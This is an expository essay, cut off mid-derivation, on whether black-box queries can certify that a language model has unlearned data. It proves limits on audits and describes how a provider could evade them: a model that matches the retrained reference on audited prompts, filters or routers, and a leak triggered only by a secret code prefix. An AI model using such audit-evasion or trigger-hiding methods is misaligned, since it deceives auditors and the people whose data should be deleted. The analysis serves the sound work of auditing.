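# Can finitely many queries certify that a model has forgotten its training data?

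## What would it mean to certify that a model has forgotten?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Cao and Yang introduced it under that name in 2015, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back more than two decades, to work on "decremental learning" in simpler classifiers.

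In an invented example, a company trains a language model on web text that includes a village newsletter giving Edith Pallow's home address, 27 Coopers Yard. Edith asks the company to delete the page. The company can easily erase it from its disks, but training has already used it, along with many other pages, to make small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. As Bogen and colleagues stress, nobody can find one training example among those numbers and cut it out.

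The newsletter page is the *forget set*, the training data whose influence the company has to remove. The rest of the training data is the *retain set*. The usual standard for success is the *retrained reference*, a model that the company trains from scratch on the retain set alone. The company could deploy that model, but retraining a large model for every removal request costs far too much.

*Exact unlearning* yields models with the same distribution as retraining would. Retraining itself qualifies, and so do some schemes that need less computation. In one, described in the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the company splits its data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines them. Edith's request then requires retraining only one sub-model, but the company has to plan for this before it trains anything. *Approximate unlearning* starts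 from the finished model and edits its weights. Gradient ascent, a common method, changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting the forget set. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of such methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that none reaches equivalence with a retrained model.

### How close is close enough?

The usual measure of closeness borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and R for the retain set. Let A be the training procedure, which involves chance (in the starting weights, for instance), and U the unlearning procedure. Then U is *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set S of possible models,

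$$\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R)\in S]+\delta$$

$$\Pr[A(R)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F)\in S]+\delta$$

*Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes ε as a multiplicative margin of error and δ as an additive one, and equates (0, 0)-unlearning with exact unlearning.

Let S be the set of models that give Edith's address when asked where she lives. Other pages mention her street, so perhaps 2% of retrained models would guess right. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most 2.3% of unlearned models may give the address, and the other inequality requires that at least 1.7% do. A method that made every model refuse the question would break the guarantee, because the company's models would be recognisably different from models that never saw the newsletter.

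The definition compares distributions because retraining has no single result. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, rebuilt the retrained reference several times for small language models. Between rebuilds, the log-probability of an individual fact moved by 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile in the median model family, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. An auditor who tests one deployed model therefore sees a single draw, but the guarantee concerns all the models the procedure might have produced. Matching answers would not establish exact unlearning either. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes exact unlearning as equality of the two distributions, "not agreement on a finite prompt set".

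### Three claims in one word

When the company tells Edith that its model has forgotten her address, it could be claiming any of these:

- **Output:** the model does not give the address.
- **Knowledge:** the model does not hold the address, so nobody could recover it from the weights.
- **Origin:** the newsletter page had no part in producing the model.

The simplest response to Edith's letter is to leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that blocks any reply containing "Coopers Yard". Anyone who asks where Edith Pallow lives then gets a refusal, so the output claim is true, at least for ordinary questions. The knowledge claim and the origin claim are both false, because the weights are still the ones that training on the newsletter produced. Yang and Yeung built a subtler version for their experiments. In a model that had learned a set of facts, they subtracted 10 from the score it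 gives each token (word or word fragment) of the answers. This cuts a token's odds relative to other tokens by a factor of about 22,000 but leaves the knowledge intact.

A change of this kind, which keeps a model from showing knowledge it still holds, is called *suppression*. One sign of it is that a little further training restores the answer faster than it would teach it to a model that never learned it. Another sign can be found in the model's internal representations. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares these before and after unlearning, and counts the information about the target that both versions carry as residual knowledge. Both checks require more than a conversation with the model.

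Conversely, a model retrained without a piece of information may still produce it. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company can delete a phone number from its data, retrain from scratch, and still end up with a model that produces the number, because the model has learned the patterns phone numbers follow. If a parish register in the retain set repeats Edith's address, the retrained reference will learn it from there.

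| Model | Does not output the address | Does not hold the address | Newsletter had no part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model behind a filter | yes | no | no |
| Original model, edited until no trace remains | yes | yes | no |
| Retrained model, address also in the retain set | no | no | yes |
| Retrained model, address nowhere else | yes, barring a lucky guess | yes | yes |

Approximate unlearning is meant to produce the edited model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even then, the deleted data helped determine how the company arrived at the final weights. They treat deletion as a claim about the procedure, partly because different data can yield the same model.

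### The quarrel over the word

Researchers disagree about which of these goals should be called "unlearning" for language models. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained reference as the baseline. Under their definition, refusal training, output filters, fact editing and scrambling internal representations would need other names.

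Their best example is a model that a company trained, without permission, on another firm's worked mathematical reasoning. The company later makes the model fail every problem in that dataset. If the model still solves new problems better than it would have without the data, the data still influences it, and a test built from the original problems will not detect this. They also show how the loose usage distorts scoring. Many evaluations count the words a model's answer shares with the correct one and treat less overlap as better. But a reference model retrained without the data often gets an answer partly right, so a model that refuses every question scores better than the reference it is meant to imitate.

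There are reasonable objections to defining unlearning against a retrained baseline. In many deployments the harm lies in exposure, so a model that never reveals the address does what people need. Retraining a frontier model to obtain the baseline is often infeasible. Many requests also name a fact or a capability rather than a dataset, and Xu and colleagues note that the contributing records may be unknown. Yoon and colleagues answer that non-disclosure is a worthwhile goal but should be called non-disclosure, and that the retrained baseline is still the right one even when it is expensive. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if every use came with a qualifier and a stated baseline.

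For auditing alone, the strict usage is more defensible because it gives "has the model forgotten?" a definite answer, even if finding that answer is impractical. It doesn't cover requests without a forget set, but it does cover Edith's, because the company knows which page she means.

### The audit as a game

Several groups have reason to want proof from outside the company that a model has forgotten. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, with exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as still up for debate. Copyright holders want their works out of models, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon. Taking a company's word for it has worked poorly in the past. *Governing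 AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Everalbum and Clearview AI, which kept personal data after explicit deletion requests.

We can treat certification as a game between two parties. The *provider* runs the model and claims to have deleted the forget set. The *auditor* checks the claim, usually with *black-box access*, meaning the auditor can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the weights or training records. Outside testers often have only this access, according to *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (2026).

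1. The provider receives the deletion request and deploys some model.
2. The auditor sends n queries, perhaps choosing each in the light of earlier answers. The full record of queries and responses is the *transcript*.
3. From the transcript alone, the auditor passes or fails the model.

The *false-acceptance rate*, *a*, is the probability that the audit passes a model that still holds the data. The *false-rejection rate*, *b*, is the probability that it fails a model that has forgotten the data. An audit is *sound* if *a* is low and *complete* if *b* is low.

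Either error rate is easy to eliminate alone, since an auditor can fail every model to get a = 0 or pass every model to get b = 0. A certificate's value depends on both rates. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has forgotten by (1 − b)/a. If both rates are 5%, the odds rise 19-fold. If b = 0 and a = 50%, they only double. An auditor who decides by coin toss has a = b = 50%, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

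A test can also reject a model that has never seen the forget set. In *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), this happened to an exactly retrained model when it was tested with a membership metric, which judges from a model's behaviour whether particular texts were in its training data. The metric's AUC was 0.257, where 0.5 means chance. An auditor who relied on it would have wrongly accused the provider. The paper's remedy is to run the metric on an exactly retrained model first and trust it only if that model passes, but an outside auditor rarely has such a model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions anchored to retraining "generally not auditable" because the retrained model is unknown.

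In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020) were the first to formalize deletion checks as a hypothesis test that distinguishes an honest server from a malicious one. They note that for a given number of queries, an auditor can lower one error rate only by raising the other. Their test got both rates below one in a thousand with 30 queries. But it relied on secret triggers that 5% of the users had planted in half of their data before training, and Edith planted none in the village newsletter.

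Lin and colleagues connect the two rates to the (ε, δ) guarantee. Let a be, for the moment, the chance of passing a model that came out of the unlearning procedure. Then every test, even one that inspects the whole model, obeys

$$b+e^{\varepsilon}a\ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{\varepsilon}b+a\ge 1-\delta .$$

With ε = 0.1, a negligible δ and b = 5%, at least 94% of the unlearned models pass. They should, since by the definition they have forgotten almost perfectly. At ε = 5, the same inequalities would allow a to fall below 1%. Sloppy unlearning is detectable in principle, but the inequalities don't provide a test for it.

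### Who chose the model?

The value of a depends heavily on how the provider picked the model, which the discussion so far leaves open. An honest provider with an imperfect method might run gradient ascent on the newsletter page, find that the model no longer completes the sentence about Edith, and believe the model has forgotten the page. A paraphrased question may still get the model to reveal the address. Because this provider did not tailor the model to the audit, researchers can estimate a by running common unlearning methods and counting how many of the bad results pass.

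A strategic provider chooses its model in order to pass. It might keep the original and send every prompt that names Edith Pallow to a clean model. Yang and Yeung also built such a router. According to Lin and colleagues, providers have a motive to cheat because unlearning lowers a model's accuracy, and therefore its commercial value, and outsiders cannot see whether it took place. An average over common methods gives little assurance against this provider. The auditor has to ensure that a is low for the worst model in the *candidate class*, the set of models that the auditor assumes the provider might have deployed. Yang and Yeung therefore limit their own screening test to "methods-as-produced" and do not claim that it works against models built to defeat it.

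### Why a leak counts for more than silence

*Certification* establishes that deletion happened, and *falsification* establishes that it did not. Suppose the auditor's fortieth question asks how to get to Edith's house from the station, and the model's directions end at 27 Coopers Yard. If the address appears nowhere in the retain set and a retrained reference would almost never guess it, the auditor can stop there and reject the claim of deletion, even though the model refused the previous 39 questions.

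Forty refusals out of forty would establish much less. The model may have forgotten, but it is also possible that a filter caught the name, that the auditor asked the wrong questions, or that the model never memorised the page. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) examines that last possibility in financial models by comparing ten models trained with a given year of data against ten trained without it. In 17 of 100 test settings, the two groups' losses differed by less than two standard deviations. An audit would have had little to detect in those settings, even though retraining without the year made its deletion certain.

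Passing a well-built test does not establish that a model has forgotten either. Yang and Yeung's screen checks whether a model shows more knowledge of the deleted facts than of comparable facts it was never trained on, and a pass means only "not demonstrably retaining". Of the 322 models that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that none of the field's standard measures gives the user direct, verifiable evidence of deletion.

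An auditor can disprove a claim of forgetting with one question that gets the model to reveal the address, but certifying forgetting from answers alone requires knowing that no such question exists. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token prompts, so an audit of a million queries leaves almost all of them untested.

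## Can a fixed procedure of finitely many questions prove deletion?

Xue and colleagues warn that checks based on a model's outputs leave room for false claims of forgetting. If the auditor fixes a procedure of finitely many questions in advance, better questions alone cannot solve this problem. A short proof shows that the auditor must also assume something about the model.

### The argument for a fixed list

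In the first case, models always give the same answer to the same prompt, and an auditor writes down a list Q of n prompts before the audit begins. The retrained reference answers a prompt x with $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and the original model, which trained on the village newsletter, answers with $f_{\text{old}}(x)$. The *revealing set* consists of the prompts that a model that kept the knowledge answers differently from the retrained reference. In Edith's case, it includes "Where does Edith Pallow live?" and many paraphrases.

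Now define a third model, which agrees with the reference on the list and with the original model everywhere else:

$$f_Q(x)=\begin{cases} f_{\text{ref}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } Q,\\ f_{\text{old}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If Q leaves out even one prompt that gets the address from the original model, that prompt gets it from $f_Q$ too. So $f_Q$ still holds the data. (Whether a network of a given size could compute $f_Q$ is a separate question. The proof requires only that the auditor can't rule it out.)

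Suppose the auditor examines $f_{\text{ref}}$ and then $f_Q$. The answers match on every prompt in Q, so the two transcripts are identical. The auditor decides from the transcript alone and therefore has to give both models the same verdict. Passing both means accepting a model that holds the data, and failing both means rejecting one that has truly forgotten. Tossing a coin after reading the transcript doesn't help either, because the auditor then passes both models with the same probability. Taking a for $f_Q$ and b for the reference,

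$$a = 1-b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a+b=1.$$

An audit that wrongly fails the reference 5% of the time will pass $f_Q$ 95% of the time. It therefore can't tell the two models apart better than chance, however many prompts are on its finite list.

Suppose the forty prompts ask for Edith's address in several languages, as directions from the station, and as a parcel label. $f_Q$ gives the reference's reply to all forty, but it answers "27" to a forty-first prompt asking which house on Coopers Yard belongs to the Pallows. The auditor can add that prompt to the list, but there is another $f_Q$ for the longer list, which gives the reference's reply to all forty-one prompts and still reveals the address on some other prompt.

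The same reasoning is standard in the theory of query complexity, which counts how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, consider how to decide whether any of N bits is 1. They imagine an adversary who replies "0" to each of the first N − 1 queries, which leaves the answer open until the last bit. In an audit, each prompt corresponds to one bit, which is 1 if the model's answer reveals the address. A single 1 is enough to falsify the claim of deletion, while certifying it takes all N queries. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials* gives the same two figures for the smallest proof that some bit is 1 and the smallest proof that none is.

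### Procedure first, model second

The proof fixes the list Q before choosing the model $f_Q$, so it shows that for every list there is a model that defeats it. No single model defeats every list. By construction, each $f_Q$ has a revealing prompt outside Q, and it fails as soon as an auditor asks that prompt.

To exploit the argument deliberately, then, a provider needs some idea of what the auditor will ask. This is often realistic, because the auditor may use a published benchmark or repeat last year's questions. A similar problem arises in fairness audits, where an outsider checks whether a model treats groups of people equally. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that current practice requires regulators to notify platforms before an audit. The platform can then give the auditor different answers from the ones its users get.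 The finite-query argument doesn't require this, since $f_Q$ gives everyone the same answers.

Keeping the list of questions secret helps only until the first audit, because asking the questions discloses them. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, point out that a company can change its model after an audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. In their example, the auditor queries a random half of the inputs in one group and gets an accurate estimate of the disparity between groups. The company can then shift the true disparity by as much as 0.5 by changing its answers on the other half. A deletion certificate has the same weakness if the provider can update the model after the audit and the next auditor reuses the list.

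### Models that answer at random

Language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get different answers. The argument still holds if f(x) is a probability distribution over replies and $f_Q$ is defined as before. The two transcripts may differ in wording, but they have the same distribution, so again a + b = 1.

The provider's model does not have to match the reference exactly. *Total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let P be the distribution of transcripts from the reference and P′ the distribution from some model that holds the data. "The auditor passes this transcript" is an event, with probability 1 − b under P and a under P′. These differ by at most the total variation distance, so

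$$a+b\;\ge\;1-\mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

Srivastava (2026) proves an equivalent statement for safety testing in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. If the two models are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2.

Small differences add up over many queries. Suppose that on each prompt in the list, the two models' reply distributions are within τ of each other, and that the models draw each reply independently. Then a + b is at least (1 − τ)ⁿ, by the reasoning Srivastava uses for repeated samples. With τ = 0.0001 and a thousand queries, a + b is at least 0.905, so the audit is close to useless. With fifty thousand queries, the lower bound drops below 0.01 and no longer rules out a good audit. Nearly matching the reference on the list therefore protects a model only from auditors who can make a limited number of queries, while an exact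 match protects it however often the questions are repeated.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A competent auditor chooses each question based on the earlier answers. If the model mentions Coopers Yard, the auditor next asks for the house number, and if the model refuses to answer, the auditor rephrases. Yan and Zhang define such an auditor formally as a series of functions, each of which takes the questions and answers so far and returns the next question, and a final function that turns the whole transcript into a result. A conversation with memory also fits this definition if we treat everything said so far as part of the prompt.

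In a single forty-round run with the reference, the auditor encounters only forty situations. This procedure looks much harder to defeat because a plan for all forty rounds would have to provide for about 1.1 trillion situations, even if each question had only two possible answers.

We run the auditor's rule on the reference and let Q be the set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it produces. We then define $f_Q$ as before and run the same rule on it. The first question depends on no earlier answers, so it is again $x_1$, and because $x_1$ is in Q, $f_Q$ gives the same answer as the reference. The second question is a fixed function of the first exchange, so it is again $x_2$, and its answer matches too. By induction the whole transcript is the same, so the trillion other situations never arise and a + b = 1. Follow-up questions are useful when an answer contains a clue, but here the answers from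 $f_Q$ contain no clue that the reference's answers don't.

Combining follow-up questions with random replies takes a little more work, because one run no longer shows every question that the auditor might ask. Let g be a model that differs from the reference only on some set B of revealing prompts. Let p be the probability that an auditor who is questioning the reference ever asks a prompt in B. Until that happens, the two interviews have the same distribution, which is also the central step in Srivastava's theorem on adaptive evaluators. It follows that

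$$a+b\;\ge\;1-p.$$

Suppose there are a million revealing prompts, and divide them into a thousand groups of a thousand. An auditor with forty questions asks, on average, at most 0.04 prompts per group, so for at least one group the chance p that the auditor asks any of its prompts is at most 0.04. Let g reveal the address on that group and match the reference on everything else. Then a + b is at least 0.96, even though g reveals the address on a thousand prompts.

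### When the auditor can ask everything

The proof assumes that the list leaves out a revealing prompt. If the input space is small enough, an auditor can rule this out by testing every input. For example, a loan model that takes ten yes-or-no answers has 1,024 possible inputs. If the auditor tests them all, $f_Q$ is the reference. Testing 1,023 would not be enough if the remaining input might be the revealing one. If the model's outputs vary randomly, the auditor has to repeat each input many times, and some statistical error remains.

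At a billion queries a second, asking a language model all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible twenty-token prompts would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same kind of calculation for a much simpler device, a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and each took tens of microseconds, so he calculated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years.

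In principle, an auditor needs to test only the revealing set, not the whole input space. If that set were short and somebody could list it, a finite audit would be enough. For a home address, the set contains every paraphrase, translation, riddle and role-play that would get the original model to reveal the address, and nobody knows how to list those. The auditor also couldn't find the set's boundary by questioning the deployed model, because $f_Q$ gives the reference's answer to every query the auditor asks.

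### When the auditor knows what kind of model it is

$f_Q$ also has to belong to the candidate class. If the auditor can justify a narrow class, a handful of queries may be enough.

Take a linear model with d inputs:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+c.$$

A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, the d weights and the constant c. The model returns c when every input is zero, and c plus an input's weight when that input is 1 and the rest are zero. These d + 1 queries therefore tell the auditor the whole function. For example, suppose d = 2 and the model returns 3 at (0, 0), 5 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). Then c = 3, $w_1$ = 2 and $w_2$ = −1, so the auditor knows without another query that the model returns 13 at (10, 10). No other linear model fits those three answers, so the class contains no $f_Q$ that agrees with this model on the list and differs from it elsewhere.

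The number and choice of queries both matter. After only the first two answers, $w_2$ could still be anything. Three queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would still leave $w_2$ undetermined, because the points lie on a line and the answers determine only $c$ and the sum of the weights. The answers must also be free of noise.

An auditor who knows the function must still compare it with the retrained reference. This can be easy in ordinary least-squares regression. If the retain set determines the weights uniquely, an auditor who holds that set can compute them and check whether they match the model's.

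In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that this also works in practice by copying models from their answers alone. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, passes a linear function through a fixed curve to produce a probability. Undoing the curve turns each answer into a linear equation, so d + 1 exact answers are again necessary and sufficient. The copies took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and their probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion.

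The guarantee weakens as the answers carry less information or the class grows. According to *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), if a linear classifier returns only "yes" or "no", an auditor needs on the order of d log(1/ε) queries to learn it to within an error of ε. No finite number of queries brings ε to zero. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. That is close enough for stealing a model, but the remaining 0.04% would matter to an auditor looking for a single address.

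The linear example also assumes that the system is linear, which its three queries cannot verify. A system that computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 3$ everywhere except at (10, 10) gives the same three answers. A linear model behind a filter might too, although the combined system is not linear. The auditor therefore has to know from some other source that the entire deployed system is linear. More queries can't establish this, because any finite set of answers that fits a linear model also fits a system with an exception at some other input.

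The limit also applies to small classes. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) describes a class that contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each input, a function that is 1 on that input alone. With N inputs, the class has N + 1 functions, a tiny fraction of the 2ᴺ possible. Identifying the zero function takes queries on all N inputs, while any other function can be identified with one query, on the input where it is 1. If 1 means "reveals the address", the class contains one model that has forgotten and N models with a single leak each. Certifying the model that has forgotten takes all N queries because, if any input is left out, the model that leaks only on that input gives the same answers.

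For a finite class, Yan and Zhang show how to calculate the expense exactly. Their auditor keeps track of the *version space*, the candidates that agree with every answer so far. They measure fairness, but their recursion carries over to the question of whether a model has forgotten. Let V be a version space and V(x, y) what is left of it after the model answers y to query x. If all the models in V have forgotten, or all of them still hold the data, no more queries are necessary and Cost(V) = 0. Otherwise

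$$\text{Cost}(V)=1+\min_x\max_y\,\text{Cost}\big(V(x,y)\big).$$

The auditor picks the query that leaves the fewest queries still needed after the worst possible answer. This strategy never needs more than Cost(V) queries. An auditor who follows any fixed rule with fewer queries will misjudge at least one model in the class. In the single-leak class, Cost(V) is N because each "no leak" answer removes just one candidate.

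### How far Yang and Yeung take it

Yang and Yeung use a finite-query impossibility argument to explain why some of their suppressed models passed all their output tests. They limit it to protocols that are oracle-free (the auditor lacks the retrained reference), forward-only (the auditor runs the model but does not train it further) and black-box, with an unrestricted class of candidate models. They refer readers to Section 9 of their paper for the argument, but that section proves an identifiability theorem about when someone without the retrained reference can pick an adequately unlearned model from a pool. It contains no theorem about finitely many queries, so the derivation above is a reconstruction from standard query-complexity arguments.

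The reconstruction covers more than Yang and Yeung's stated scope in two respects. First, the audit need not be oracle-free. Even an auditor with a perfect copy of the retrained reference would find no difference between its answers and those of $f_Q$ on the chosen prompts. Second, Yang and Yeung list adaptive and randomised querying as open, but the reconstruction already covers adaptive auditors who follow a fixed rule. As described earlier, the provider can run the rule on the reference and match the path it takes. Random questions do need separate treatment, because a provider who doesn't know the auditor's random draw cannot work out the list beforehand.

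Their other exclusions are justified because white-box access gives the auditor information that is not in the transcript, and a known training pipeline or a restricted set of methods may remove $f_Q$ from the candidate class, as linearity did.

### Does this condemn all testing?

A sceptic could object that the finite-query argument is not specific to unlearning. Any finite set of observations is compatible with a rule that changes at the next one, and philosophers have long debated what justifies us in expecting it not to, a question they call the problem of induction. Dijkstra made a similar point about software, that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Yet people sensibly rely on tests of software, bridges and medicines. If the finite-query argument implies that they shouldn't, its standard of proof may be too high.

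The objection is logically correct. The proof uses almost nothing about unlearning, and would work for any property that might show up only on inputs nobody has tried. But cases differ in how reasonable it is to dismiss $f_Q$. Faults in a multiplier come from design slips and bad components, which don't depend on which products the tester plans to try. A circuit that was right on exactly the tested products and wrong on the rest would be extremely unlikely, so the tester can leave it out of the candidate class. It is also reasonable to dismiss $f_Q$ when an honest provider uses an imperfect method, since nothing steers the method's failures away from Q.

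The dismissal is not reasonable if the provider can choose a model with the audit in mind. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor can reasonably expect to see, which is the same as the candidate class. They prove that if this prior contains at least one fair model and the platform knows the prior, the platform can always appear both fair and honest by presenting a fair model from the set. They conclude that auditors should keep their prior knowledge private. The theorem is about fairness, but a similar problem can arise when an auditor tries to certify deletion by narrowing the candidate class. The provider may show the auditor a model from inside the class while running one from outside it.

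A fixed test can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Suppose a company tries fifty unlearning settings and ships the one with the best score on a public benchmark. This process favors models whose failures lie outside the benchmark. It may well be a more common danger than deliberate cheating, and an auditor who trusts the provider's good faith would miss it.

Dijkstra's remedy for the multiplier was to reason from its internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. A certificate of deletion likewise needs more than a transcript. It must also give a reason to believe that the provider did not deploy $f_Q$ or anything like it. Being told that the model passed forty questions gives Edith no such reason. She has part of one if she is also told that the company could not have predicted the questions, or that it ran only the specified unlearning code, and she can ask what evidence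 supports either claim.

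## Does asking random questions remove the limit?

If an auditor chooses questions by a fixed rule, the provider can run the same rule beforehand and prepare for the questions it produces. Edith's company, for example, could build a model that doesn't reveal her address in response to any forty questions the company can predict, but it can't predict questions that the auditor draws at random after the company has committed to a model. How much the auditor gains from random questions depends on how often one would find a leak.

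### How many random questions find a leak?

Suppose the auditor draws each query from a stated distribution, for example by picking at random from a large pool of prompts about village residents. The *revealing mass* μ is the probability that one such query falls in the revealing set. A single query misses with probability 1 − μ, and n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, so

$$\Pr[\text{at least one leak}]=1-(1-\mu)^n .$$

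Because (1 − μ)ⁿ is at most $e^{-\mu n}$, n = ln(1/η)/μ random queries keep the probability of missing every leak at or below η. If μ is one in a million, a 95% chance of finding a leak (η = 0.05) takes about 3 million queries, since ln(1/η) is about 3. A 99% chance takes about 4.6 million. The number of possible prompts does not appear in the formula, so an auditor who can rely on μ being reasonably large does not need to try all 10⁹⁴ of them.

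Srivastava gives this count as a theorem about rare triggers in safety tests and writes that detection "requires" ln(1/η)/μ queries, but the proof shows only that this many are enough. The difference hardly matters for rare leaks. At μ = 0.001, the formula gives 2,996 queries for 95% detection, when 2,995 are enough. At μ = ½, it gives six, when five are enough.

The revealing mass μ depends on the distribution of queries as well as the model. Suppose a model leaks the address on one in a hundred prompts about Edith, and one prompt in ten million of the service's ordinary traffic is about her. An auditor who samples ordinary traffic has μ = 10⁻⁹ and needs about 3 billion queries. An auditor who samples only prompts about Edith has μ = 0.01 and needs about 300. But if the model leaks only when somebody asks who lives at each house in Coopers Yard, without naming her, the second auditor's μ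 is zero and no number of queries will find the leak.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a leak when one appears, that a revealing prompt produces the address every time, and that the provider answers the auditor as it would answer anyone else. If revealing prompts produce the address on only a tenth of tries, the audit takes ten times as many queries.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make doctored answers riskier in fairness audits. The provider first answers a large set of candidate questions and commits to those answers. The auditor then looks up a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps a database's owner from learning which entries were fetched. Suppose a provider wants to hide an excess gap of one percentage point between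 two equal groups. If it knows which 400 people the auditor will check, it only has to change two answers. If the 400 are hidden among 2,000 candidates, it has to change ten, plus more for a margin of safety. The auditor also includes a few questions whose true answers it already knows. In calculations on three datasets, hiding the draw often roughly doubled the chance that one of these questions exposed the provider.

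The same protocol would force Edith's company to keep her address out of the model's answer to every prompt in the candidate set. But that set is finite and the company has seen it, so a model that leaks her address only on prompts outside the set would still pass.

### What can a random auditor guarantee?

The detection formula is useful to an auditor who can assume a minimum μ. An auditor who wants a guarantee against every model in the candidate class may have no such minimum, and then a weaker form of the limit on fixed lists still applies.

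The earlier argument about groups of revealing prompts extends to any number of groups. Take N sets of prompts, no two of which overlap, and for each set a model that reveals the address on those prompts and matches the retrained reference everywhere else. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an auditor questioning the reference, by any mixture of chance and follow-up, ever asks a prompt from set i. Since n questions touch at most n of the sets, the $p_i$ add up to at most n, and at least one of them is no larger than n/N. For the corresponding model,

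$$a\;\ge\;1-b-\frac{n}{N}.$$

With a million queries, 10¹² possible sets and a false-rejection rate of 5%, some model that kept the address has at least a 94.9999% chance of passing the audit.

A simple example has more than 10¹² sets. Suppose a model gives Edith's address only when the prompt opens with one particular code of eight letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such codes, and the prompts that open with each one form a separate set.

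The provider can pick a code at random without knowing anything about the auditor, whereas exploiting a fixed list required some knowledge of the list. Since the average of the $p_i$ is also at most n/N, a random choice passes with probability at least 1 − b − n/N, averaged over the codes, whatever the auditor's method. Repeated audits don't help much. A thousand auditors with a million queries each would together have at most a 0.1% chance of finding a leak hidden at random in one of 10¹² sets.

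If the auditor picks n of the N sets at random and asks one prompt from each, the chance of finding the leak is exactly n/N. If the reference never gives the address, this audit has b = 0 and a = 1 − n/N. This meets the bound, so no other strategy can do better.

### Does such a rare leak count?

One could object that a model that reveals a fact in response to only one code in trillions has forgotten it for practical purposes. If the service received a billion prompts a day, each opening with a random code, the right code would come up about once in eight years. A retrained reference model might produce "27 Coopers Yard" more often than that by guessing house numbers.

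This is a good objection if nobody knows the code. But if somebody at the company knows it, they can get the address on the first try, every time, and can pass the code on. The revealing mass is close to zero for the auditor and 1 for the insider. The reference may guess the address by luck, but no prompt makes it reliably right, so it gives the insider nothing comparable.

Between these extremes are people who know something about Edith. A former neighbour might ask about the bell-ringer everyone called Edie who kept geese behind the chapel. An auditor's random sample would almost never include that question, but someone looking for her could well ask it. For the output claim, then, the relevant mass should be measured over the questions of people who might want the address, for which the general public's questions are a poor substitute.

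The knowledge claim is easier to settle. If a code reliably produces the address, the model still holds it, however rare the code is. This matters in practice because, according to Yoon and colleagues, a model that seems to have forgotten something can still reveal it when asked a different kind of question. Withholding answers is therefore not enough for an application that needs forgetting to survive even harmless later processing.

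### How wrong can an estimate of risk be?

Many auditors want an estimate of how much harm a model will do in use, rather than a pass or a fail. Srivastava's theorems concern such estimates. They compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of trigger inputs. A test input is a trigger with probability μ, and an input in real use is a trigger with probability ν. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models' average losses in real use, called their risks, then differ by νL.

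ν can be far larger than μ without any deceit. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and then somebody buys the car in a region where it snows on almost every trip.

The proofs use *Le Cam's two-point method*, a standard way to show that no estimator can be accurate:

1. Choose two models whose true risks differ by Δ but whose transcripts are hard to tell apart.
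2. Turn the auditor's estimate into a verdict by asking which of the two risks it is closer to. Whenever the verdict is wrong, the estimate is off by at least Δ/2.
3. Toss a coin to decide which model the auditor faces. By the earlier bound on the two error rates, the verdict is then wrong with probability at least (1 − TV)/2.

The average error is therefore at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{4}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

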